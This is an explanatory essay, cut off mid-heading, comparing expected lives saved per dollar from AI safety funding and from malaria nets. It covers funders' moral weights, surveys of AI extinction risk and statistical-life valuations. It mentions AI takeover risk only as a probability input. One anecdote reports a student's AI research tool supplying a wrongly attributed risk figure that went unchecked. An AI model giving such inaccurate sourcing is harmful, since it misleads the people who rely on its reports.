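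Giving a 1% raise to 100 people who each earn $50,000 costs $50,000 in total. Their combined gain is one natural-log unit of income, so the funder values one log unit at $50,000, whoever receives it. Doubling one person's income for a year is about 0.69 of a log unit, or $35,000. The funder values a year of healthy life at $100,000, or two log units. A grant reaches 1,000x if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100, or if each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000.

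The $100,000 is double the value Open Philanthropy used before November 2021. Alexander Berger, who helped choose the old figure, recalled thinking that a year of life shouldn't be worth much more than US GDP per person, a view he later considered mistaken. For the new figure, Open Philanthropy reviewed studies of how people trade money against the risk of death. In rich countries, people valued an extra year of life at 2.5 to 4 years of income. Evidence from poorer countries was thin and varied widely. One study in rural Bangladesh suggested about 62% of a year's income, and another in China suggested about seven years. GiveWell's 2019 survey implied 2.1 to 3.8 years of income, and research on life satisfaction suggested about four log units.

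Open Philanthropy settled on two, which is at the low end of most of this evidence, because it wanted to stay close to GiveWell and worried about making a large change that it might have to reverse. It considered any exact choice fairly arbitrary and preferred a number that was visibly approximate.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, averages three approaches to valuing a life. Its *Our approach to moral weights* describes one of them as deferring to Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, so agreement between these evaluators is weaker evidence than it might seem.

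To score a program that prevents deaths, the funder must also decide how many healthy years are lost with each death. Life tables for Kenya suggest that a young child who dies of malaria loses 68 years. The Global Burden of Disease study, which applies one ideal lifespan to everyone, counts at least 84 years. Open Philanthropy inferred 51 years from GiveWell's weights. At 1,000x, the funder can therefore pay up to $5,100 to prevent such a death. With the Kenyan figure, the limit would be $6,800.

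Coefficient Giving uses this unit only for what it calls global health and wellbeing. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that the unit does not cover farm animal welfare or global catastrophic risks, so the funder's AI safety grants have no score to compare with that of a grant for bed nets.

### How the bar moves

Coefficient Giving's bar depends on how much money it has and what else it could fund. The bar was 100x before 2019 and then roughly 1,000x. In 2023 the funder raised it to slightly over 2,000x because its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and it had found more promising grants, including in catastrophic risks. In July 2026 it lowered the bar to about 1,000x because it expected to have far more money in future, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). A grant that saved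 a healthy year for $90 would have failed in 2024 and passed in late 2026, even though it did the same amount of good.

The two funders also apply their bars differently. Berger and Oehlsen, who wrote about the 2023 increase, described GiveWell as close to ranking all grants in a single list by score and funding from the top until the money ran out. Their own organisation mostly set yearly budgets for each program and left many choices to specialist staff. About 75% of its projected internal spending on global health and wellbeing for 2024 came from budgets it had already promised. Berger and Oehlsen expected some grants to fall below the bar.

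### Translating one unit into the other

Coefficient Giving pays for many of the grants GiveWell recommends, so it needs to know how a GiveWell score compares with its own. If the last dollar does more good at one organisation than at the other, moving money to that organisation helps more people.

Converting between GiveWell's and Coefficient Giving's units depends partly on their moral weights. GiveWell values a year of healthy life at 2.3 doublings of consumption, or about 1.6 log units. Coefficient Giving values it at two log units, which is 25% more. The more of a program's benefit comes from health, the higher it scores in Coefficient Giving's units relative to GiveWell's.

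The remaining part is a factor for differences in how the teams judge evidence. To estimate it, they scored samples of each other's grants in 2022 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the teams agreed closely on GiveWell's grants both times, with Coefficient Giving's 2025 scores averaging 1.11 times GiveWell's. This agreement came partly from differences that cancelled out. GiveWell marks evidence down more heavily, but it also counts secondary benefits, such as the income effects of better health, that Coefficient Giving leaves out.

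Coefficient Giving scored its own grants 1.27 times as high as GiveWell did in 2022, and roughly three times as high in 2025. Many of these grants pay for research or attempts to change policy, where most of the value may come from a few big successes. Scoring them requires guessing how often such attempts succeed and how long the effects last, and GiveWell's staff were more sceptical. Different researchers looked at different grants in the two years, so the increase doesn't show that the teams came to disagree more. Coefficient Giving concluded that the factor it had used since 2022 was probably too small.

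Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both teams' scores and raised the factor for GiveWell's grants relative to its own from 1.18 to 1.6. It doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but simple averages reproduce both numbers. If GiveWell scores one of its own grants at 1 and Coefficient Giving scores it at 1.11, the average is 1.055. If Coefficient Giving scores one of its own grants at 1 and GiveWell scores it at a third, the average is 0.67. Dividing 1.055 by 0.67 gives about 1.6. In 2022, the two teams' scores for Coefficient Giving's grants differed by a factor of only 1.27, which makes the second average 0.89 and the result 1.18. The factor therefore rose mainly because Coefficient Giving became less sure of its own grants.

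The funder had also assumed in 2023 that half the benefits of GiveWell's grants came through health. In 2024, after reviewing a sample of the grants, it raised this share to 77%. With the extra 25% for health, the multiplier for the mix of benefits went from 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.125 to 0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23 = 1.1925. The two revisions together give:

(1.6 / 1.18) × (1.1925 / 1.125) ≈ 1.36 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

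GiveWell's recommendations thus looked 44% better in Coefficient Giving's units. Nearly all of the change came from the factor for scepticism.

| | Earlier conversion | Revised conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for scepticism | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health | 50% | 77% |
| Value of GiveWell's 1x in Coefficient Giving's units | about 155x | about 222x |
| Coefficient Giving's 2,000x in GiveWell's units | about 13x | about 9x |

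The last two rows follow from Coefficient Giving's statement that its 2,000x now equals roughly 9x for GiveWell. Dividing 2,000 by 9 gives about 222, and dividing 222 by 1.44 gives about 155, the value before the revision. At that rate, 2,000x would have been about 13x for GiveWell.

Weighting the two organisations' estimates equally is a judgement. If Coefficient Giving had trusted only its own researchers, the factor would have been 1.11, and 2,000x would have equalled about 13x. If it had trusted only GiveWell's, the factor would have been about three, and 2,000x would have equalled less than 5x. Although the organisations share a history and similar values, and both were estimating effects on health and income, they couldn't convert between their units without deciding how far to trust each other's guesses. They disagreed most over research and policy grants, which resemble AI safety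 grants much more than bed nets do.

GiveWell relies less on these comparisons than Coefficient Giving does. Coefficient Giving quotes GiveWell as saying that estimates for speculative work are hard to use as guides because they are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". Coefficient Giving agrees that nobody should take the estimates literally, but it said its biggest reason for committing $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 was to equalise the value of the last dollar each organisation spends.

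The revision mattered again in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving increased that commitment to $1 billion. It converted its new bar of 1,000x to roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, below GiveWell's bar of 6x, which suggests that the last dollar does more good at GiveWell. Under the earlier conversion, 1,000x would have been about 6.5x, which would have slightly favoured Coefficient Giving's own grants. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell keeps its bar at 6x.

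## How is a reduction in AI risk turned into expected lives saved?

Donors who count only deaths can do without GiveWell's moral weights, and the usual calculation for AI safety does. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a small reduction in its probability counts as saving a small share of those lives:

cost per expected life = cost ÷ (people alive × reduction in the probability of extinction)

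Suppose $20 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point, or 0.01%. With 8 billion people alive, this saves 800,000 expected lives, at $25,000 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save five times as many lives with the same money. AI safety would match the charity if a basis point cost $4 billion (800,000 × $5,000), and would save more expected lives per dollar if it cost less.

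The break-even price depends on which health program the donor would otherwise fund. GiveWell puts the cost per life saved at $5,500 for nets and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, so AI safety has to cost less than $4.4 billion per basis point to beat the first and less than $2.8 billion to beat the second. For a program that only just meets GiveWell's current bar, at about $7,000 per death prevented, the break-even price is $5.6 billion. These figures count only people alive today, and the break-even price would be far higher for a donor who also counts future generations.

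### The $20 billion figure

The $20 billion figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra gave a cost of roughly $200 trillion per world saved. A basis point is one ten-thousandth, so this works out to $20 billion per basis point.

Cotra's estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, not for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could usefully spend all its money on protecting the long-term future if it chose to, so its staff looked at something that could absorb a great deal of money and deliberately made the estimate conservative. Cotra said they thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The $20 billion is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a basis point should cost than to a typical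 price, and the $25,000 per life doesn't show that nets are more cost-effective than AI safety work.

Later in 2021, the researcher Linchuan Zhang asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how much risk reduction they would want for their money. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, a later post on the forum, lists the answers in basis points of existential risk per $1 billion. The last two columns below express these answers in terms of expected lives saved, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

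| Whose bar | Basis points per $1 billion | Price of a basis point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Cotra's figure) | 0.05 | $20 billion | $25,000 |
| Anonymous respondent | 1 | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Oliver Habryka | 1 | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Linchuan Zhang | 3.33 | $300 million | $375 |
| Simon Skade | 6 | $167 million | $210 |
| William Kiely | 10 | $100 million | $125 |
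| Median | 2.17 | $460 million | $575 |

Everyone except Open Philanthropy wanted a price well below $4 billion. A grant that met one of these bars would beat nets even for a donor who cared only about people now alive, but the bars are not evidence that any grant meets them. Zhang described the thinking behind these figures as "very fragile". The respondents may also have been answering different questions. One commenter pointed out that Cotra was pricing the last dollar Open Philanthropy would ever spend, while the others seemed to mean grants they would make at the time.

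### How likely is the disaster?

A grant can't remove more risk than there is, so most estimates start with the probability that AI kills everyone. Researchers get this number by asking people, and it depends heavily on whom they ask. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the results of a forecasting tournament published in 2023. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 3%. Among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, the median was 0.38%.

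A survey of AI researchers from the same year asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers varied much less, with a median of 10%, but Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys.

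People who work on the problem give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that the group probably leaned towards people who already thought the risk was serious, and one critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who came to an event at Harvard, which self-selection may also explain.

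Several of these questions cover outcomes in which many people survive, whereas the formula assumes that everyone dies. One of the 59 put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A commenter on the survey quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now alive. On that guess, removing a basis point of takeover risk saves 400,000 expected lives, and the break-even price falls from $4 billion to $2 billion.

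The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent forecasts, from May and June 2026, but for a smaller catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Reducing that risk by one basis point would save at least 80,000 expected lives, a tenth of the figure for extinction.

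### Frequencies and one-off events

The malaria estimate also starts with a probability, but people can check it by counting deaths. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that, without nets, malaria would kill 0.88% of children under five each year in the areas the grant covers, or about 880 out of every 100,000. If surveys across many villages consistently found half as many deaths, GiveWell would know its figure was wrong. If it overestimates deaths in some villages and underestimates them in others, the errors partly cancel.

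Even so, GiveWell had three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before age five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) and averaged them. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them would not have been distributed otherwise. When its staff varied their assumptions, the middle half of the results ran from 5.4 to 20.8 times the cash benchmark, an about fourfold difference.

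Extinction from AI can happen at most once, so forecasts of it can't be checked against repeated outcomes. Survival to 2100 would be little evidence for a forecast of 0.38% over one of 25%, since survival is the likelier outcome under both, and after extinction nobody could compare the forecasts. Superforecasters' records on other questions are a reason to take them seriously, but those questions had answers that people could check. Errors also can't cancel as they do across villages, because the same probability applies to all 8 billion people at once.

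Expected value calculations treat one-off probabilities the same as those estimated from past frequencies. A donor can reasonably act on a one-off probability, as people do when they insure a house, but insurers base their prices on how often other houses catch fire.

### What extra money changes

The formula needs the amount by which a grant reduces risk, which is much harder to estimate than the risk itself. Some AI disasters may be impossible to prevent, and others may never happen even if nobody works on safety. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) gave researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise have the wrong aims and safety work might matter. Taylor divided this by the expected number of researchers to get the effect of one person. A reader objected that this is an average and that one more researcher probably adds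 less, since a field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that each doubling of the total research effort removes the same percentage of the risk, so later researchers add less than earlier ones. The default of 5% per doubling comes from a range of 5% to 10% suggested in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student wrote of this input, "Nobody has measured it empirically."

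People have at least counted the researchers. The student cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people in 113 organisations, roughly 600 of them in technical work. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, puts the number closer to 2,000. The counts differ partly because people disagree about which work is AI safety research. One reader of the LessWrong post thought most of these researchers worked on product safety, which may have little to do with extinction.

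Spending is harder to estimate. At a rough $200,000 per person per year for pay, computing and overheads, 1,100 people would cost $220 million a year and 2,000 would cost $400 million. More money may not buy proportionally more research. Many people at the 2026 meeting thought the field was short of talent, not funding.

Effective altruists often combine these inputs by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that comes from solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a 1% increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar would buy. The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per dollar.

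For example, take the experts' 3% chance of extinction. Removing 1% of that risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth 2.4 million expected lives. If a doubling of effort removes 5% of the risk, a 1% increase removes about 0.07%. The student's post puts the field's total effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, which would cost $3 billion at $200,000 each, so a 1% increase costs $30 million. The result is:

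2.4 million × 0.072 ≈ 172,000 expected lives for $30 million

This is about $175 per life, or $140 million per basis point. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of 3% raises the cost to about $1,400 per life, still a quarter of the cost for nets. But the 5% per doubling is a guess. If a doubling removed only 1.25% of the risk the superforecasters estimate, AI safety and nets would both cost $5,500 per life.

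### When safety work raises the risk

The calculation so far assumes that safety research helps or does nothing, but the research could also do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes one way: research that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, so companies are more likely to deploy it. If making AI safe is very hard, a system that its developers believe to be safe may not be. The danger is smaller if safety failures build up gradually, since people can then notice them and respond. The post also suggests that theoretical research is a better choice than experiments, because others are less likely to do it anyway.

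Some people think this has already happened. One reader of the student's post argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The person who wrote the LessWrong estimate also expected some people's work to be net negative, but added that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

Another reader shared default values from a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model gives a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has an effect, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the 30% chance of harm reduces the net chance of benefit from 70 to 40 percentage points, which makes the cost per expected life saved 75% higher than if harm were ignored. If harm were more likely than benefit, the grant would cause a net loss of life on average, and the formula would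 no longer give a meaningful cost per life saved.

The inputs differ in how anyone arrived at them.

| Input | Value | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8 to 8.3 billion | Measured |
| Cost of saving a life through a top health charity | $3,500 to $5,500 | Partly measured, partly guessed |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% to 3% | Elicited from forecasters and experts |
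| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% to 25% | Elicited from AI researchers and people in AI safety |
| People working on AI safety | 1,100 to 2,000 | Roughly counted |
| Spending on AI safety | $220 million to $400 million a year | Headcount multiplied by a guess |
| Share of the risk that a doubling of effort removes | 5% | Guessed |
| Chance that work which has an effect does harm | 30% | Guessed |

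### Published estimates

A few people have combined all the inputs. The post on the climate fund quotes two papers by Denkenberger, from 2021 and 2022, which include AI safety research for comparison with other ways of protecting the long-term future. The 2021 paper gives 0.08 to 50 basis points per $1 billion at a point where the field has about $3 billion. The 2022 paper gives 0.2 to 100. If these figures are reductions in extinction risk, the first range implies $25 to about $16,000 per expected life, and the second implies $12.50 to $6,250. AI safety breaks even with a charity that saves a life for $5,000 at 0.25 basis points per $1 billion, so it saves lives for less than nets do over most of both ranges.

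Others have tried to work out the value of a researcher's time. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduced an interactive tool for estimating the chance that joining the field would avert a catastrophe. The LessWrong post, which took its author a couple of hours, gives a cautious estimate and a middle one. (The author also tried a high estimate, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but gave up because the numbers were too big for the calculator.)

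In the cautious estimate, 8.3 billion people have 40 years left to live and extinction comes in 30, so each of them loses ten years. A field of 10,000 researchers works for 20 years and has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%. In expectation, this saves 8.3 million years of life, or about 40 years for every year that a researcher works, which is counted as one life. In the middle estimate, extinction is ten years away, and 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5% after five years. With some allowance for longer lives and a growing population, each researcher saves an expected life for every five minutes of work. At $200,000 per researcher a year, saving a life costs $200,000 in the cautious estimate and $8 in the middle one.

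The LessWrong post doesn't multiply by the chance that AI would have killed everyone, so its calculations are correct only if its risk reductions are in percentage points. The field then removes one basis point of risk in the cautious estimate and 250 in the middle one. If the 5% instead means a twentieth of a 3% risk, the middle estimate becomes one life for nearly three hours' work, which is still far cheaper than saving one with nets. Whether the post counts lives or years of life matters less. Counting deaths would have made the cautious estimate about four times as favourable, because its disaster takes only ten of each person's 40 years.

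The student's post compares a career in AI safety with giving to GiveWell. With inputs meant to be sceptical, including a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, a new researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5.1 million a year. This counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If it counts only the 8 billion alive today, the figure falls to roughly $450,000 a year.

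In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, noticed that the student had used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to the group, whose actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, but had been using an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked it. Using 25% makes the estimated benefit of the research about 33 times as large. The student left the post as it was, with a warning that other numbers in it were probably wrong too.

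## Why does valuing AI risk in dollars give a different answer from counting lives?

Donors can compare expected lives saved per dollar to see which of two grants saves more people. That comparison doesn't settle whether a government should fund either one, since the money could also stay with taxpayers. Governments therefore compare the cost of a safety measure with what the people it protects would pay for it. AI safety does much better on this test than in a comparison with malaria nets.

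### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a population will pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,420 a year to do a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing them. Each year, they receive a total of $14.2 million extra, and on average one of them dies. This $14.2 million is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. If new crash barriers would prevent ten deaths, the department can value that benefit at $142 million and compare it with the cost.

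According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from wages in risky jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Neither method measures what people would accept for certain death.

Agencies also change how they use the figure. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to count a child's life at twice the adult value, then dropped the idea in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by reducing ozone and fine particles. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the agency thought the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence supported. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's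 method, called using a value of zero "unprecedented" (Newsday). An agency that finds air pollution deaths too uncertain to price is unlikely to accept a price on AI risk, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values an American life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones spreads this payment over time because it would protect all of a person's remaining years. If the disaster would come within two decades, the payment amounts to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

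Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, though Jones accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

People who want $1,420 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk might not pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, because they would run short of money. Jones's model allows for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or never will. Without any safety spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part:

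risk remaining = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^S)

Here S is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Both halves are assumptions, and Jones also tries values from almost no effect to almost complete success.

With the baseline values, Jones finds that the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population.

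Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

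However, the baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but seems to weigh the result against only one year of lost consumption.

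The same problem affects Jones's test for whether to spend anything at all. Some spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is more than one. These are the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of removing the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). In the baseline, the product is 3. If the cost also covers all ten years, the factor of ten drops out and the product is 0.3, so the best level of spending would be zero.

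This doesn't make safety work a bad buy, because the baseline rests on a very pessimistic assumption about how much risk money can remove. If a year of US GDP removes only half of the removable risk, the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $900 billion. At $10 million per life, the United States should be willing to pay about $330 billion for it, counting only American lives. Cotra's deliberately conservative estimate for work on pathogens is far lower, at $20 billion per basis point. So there may still be a strong case for spending much more, but Jones's percentages of GDP are a poor guide to how much.

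In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much society would pay to eliminate the risk. Even with the low probability of disaster they attribute to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, they find it would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. This is an upper limit on useful spending because it assumes that the money is certain to work.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

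Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones with a simpler calculation. They expect a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and Shulman and Thornley's best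 guess of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what the estimate means but provides no evidence that it is right.

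We also can't learn much about AI in particular from the package, because nearly $300 billion of the costs they list are for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. But even at their lowest valuation, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

The benefit of the whole package falls to about $412 billion, barely above the cost, if analysts value years of life instead of lives and use Coefficient Giving's figure of $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Viscusi's newer estimates from the US labour market are much higher, at $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026).

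Shulman and Thornley leave out several benefits, including saving foreigners' lives, preventing smaller disasters with the same measures, and allowing future people to be born. They leave out future people deliberately, because a government that treated their never existing as an overwhelming loss might cut pensions and medical care to achieve tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

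This approach justifies little spending on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because the refuges would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

### The objection from cheaper lives

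*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) summarized Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). A commenter, Midtermist12, objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, "roughly 2,000 times cheaper" than $10 million. The same money would therefore save far more lives if spent on global health.

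Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, not to rank causes for donors. Jones counted only Americans and relied on benchmark values that officials already use. A government has to decide how much a society should spend on its own safety, while a donor wants to know where the next dollar saves the most lives.

The reply is right, and the objection also compares two different kinds of number. The $10 million is the most a government should pay to save a life, whereas the $5,000 is what it costs to save one with nets. A program that passes the government's test can cost a small fraction of $10 million per life. Preventing extinction also saves people everywhere, so even a program that costs $10 million per American life costs only about $410,000 per life worldwide, which is about 80 times the cost for nets rather than 2,000 times.

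Nets would still save more lives per dollar in many such comparisons. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life, well within what the US government is willing to pay. If we count all 5 billion people who would die, it costs up to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with their more optimistic guess about the risk. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible should prefer nets to the package as a whole, though perhaps not to its AI safety research.

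The table compares three programs that each cost $100 million. The AI program lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the net program saves a life for every $5,000, and a US road safety program prevents 20 deaths. The AI and road safety effects are invented for illustration. The last row assumes that people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to their income, and that families who receive nets live on $850 per person a year, a hundredth of US GDP per person.

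| Measure | AI program | Malaria nets | US road safety | Rank of AI program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lives, at $10 million each | $3.3 billion | $0 | $200 million | First |
| Expected lives saved anywhere | 8,000 | 20,000 | 20 | Second |
| All lives, at $10 million each | $80 billion | $200 billion | $200 million | Second |
| All lives, valued in proportion to income | More than $3.3 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | First |

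Converting lives into dollars doesn't change the ranking if every life has the same value. The AI program ranks first only if foreigners don't count, or if the lives of poor people count for less. It would save as many lives as bed nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 400,000.

### Why richer lives count for more

People can only pay with money they have, so a measure based on willingness to pay gives more weight to the rich. In the last row of the table, each life saved by nets is worth $100,000 and each American life is worth $10 million. The 330 Americans the AI program is expected to save therefore outweigh 20,000 people saved from malaria.

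US agencies partly address this problem by putting the same dollar value on every life in the country, whatever the person's income. This protects poor Americans, but it doesn't help people abroad if the analysis leaves them out. Some analyses do include them. For example, Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

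Another method is to give extra weight to dollars that go to poorer people. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they could multiply costs and benefits by:

weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4

If median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts as about $4.70 for households on $25,000 and about 10 cents for households on $400,000. The office told agencies not to apply these weights to the value of a life, because using the same value for rich and poor already corrected for differences in income.

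Applying both weights and a single value would make the same correction twice. Without a single value, the result still depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, as in Coefficient Giving's unit, the $100,000 life becomes worth $10 million, and the ranking is the same as from counting lives. With an exponent of 1.4, the same life becomes worth about $63 million, over six times as much as an American's.

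Robinson writes in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 guidance in January 2025. According to Kenkel, the administration brought back the 2003 version.

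## Which assumptions decide whether AI safety or global health comes out ahead?

If every life has the same value, the ranking of AI safety and global health depends on a few other assumptions. We can test them on the example in which $20 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point. If we count only people now alive, the safety work costs $25,000 per expected life saved and nets cost $5,000, so nets save five times as many expected lives per dollar.

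### Changing one assumption at a time

Counting future people makes the largest difference. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people born each century, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point would then save 10 billion lives in expectation. At $2 per expected life, the safety work would save 2,500 times as many lives per dollar as global health. A much shorter future would also reverse the ranking, since the two options tie when 40 billion lives are at stake. That total is the 8 billion people alive today plus a little over three centuries of births.

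A donor might count future people but give less weight to those born later. Ten billion births a century is 100 million a year. If each year of delay reduces the value of a life by 1%, all future births are worth 10 billion lives today (100 million ÷ 0.01), and bed nets come out ahead again. The ranking switches at a discount rate of about 0.3% a year, far below the 3% and 7% in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis.

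The cost-effectiveness of safety work falls in proportion to its chance of success. If that chance is a tenth of the donor's original estimate, bed nets are 50 times as cost-effective when only present people count, but safety work is still 250 times as cost-effective when all 100 trillion future people count. Safety work would lose that lead if its chance of success were 1/2,500 of the original estimate.

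The work might also backfire. If it has a 30% chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, the average reduction is 0.4 basis points, and the cost per expected life saved is two and a half times as high.

| Assumption changed | Present people only | With 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 (nets lead 5 to 1) | $2 (safety leads 2,500 to 1) |
| Success a tenth as likely | $250,000 (nets lead 50 to 1) | $20 (safety leads 250 to 1) |
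| 30% chance of equal harm | $62,500 (nets lead 12.5 to 1) | $5 (safety leads 1,000 to 1) |
| Future lives discounted at 0.1% a year | No change | $1,850 (safety leads 2.7 to 1) |
| Future lives discounted at 1% a year | No change | $11,100 (nets lead 2.2 to 1) |

If AI safety work does more harm than good on average, counting more future people makes the damage larger. A donor who expects a vast future therefore needs to be confident that the work does more good than harm, even if the size of the effect hardly matters.

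These figures include long-run effects for AI safety but not for malaria nets. Children who survive malaria may have descendants and make their countries richer, and nobody has worked out what that is worth over a million years.

### The case for counting future people

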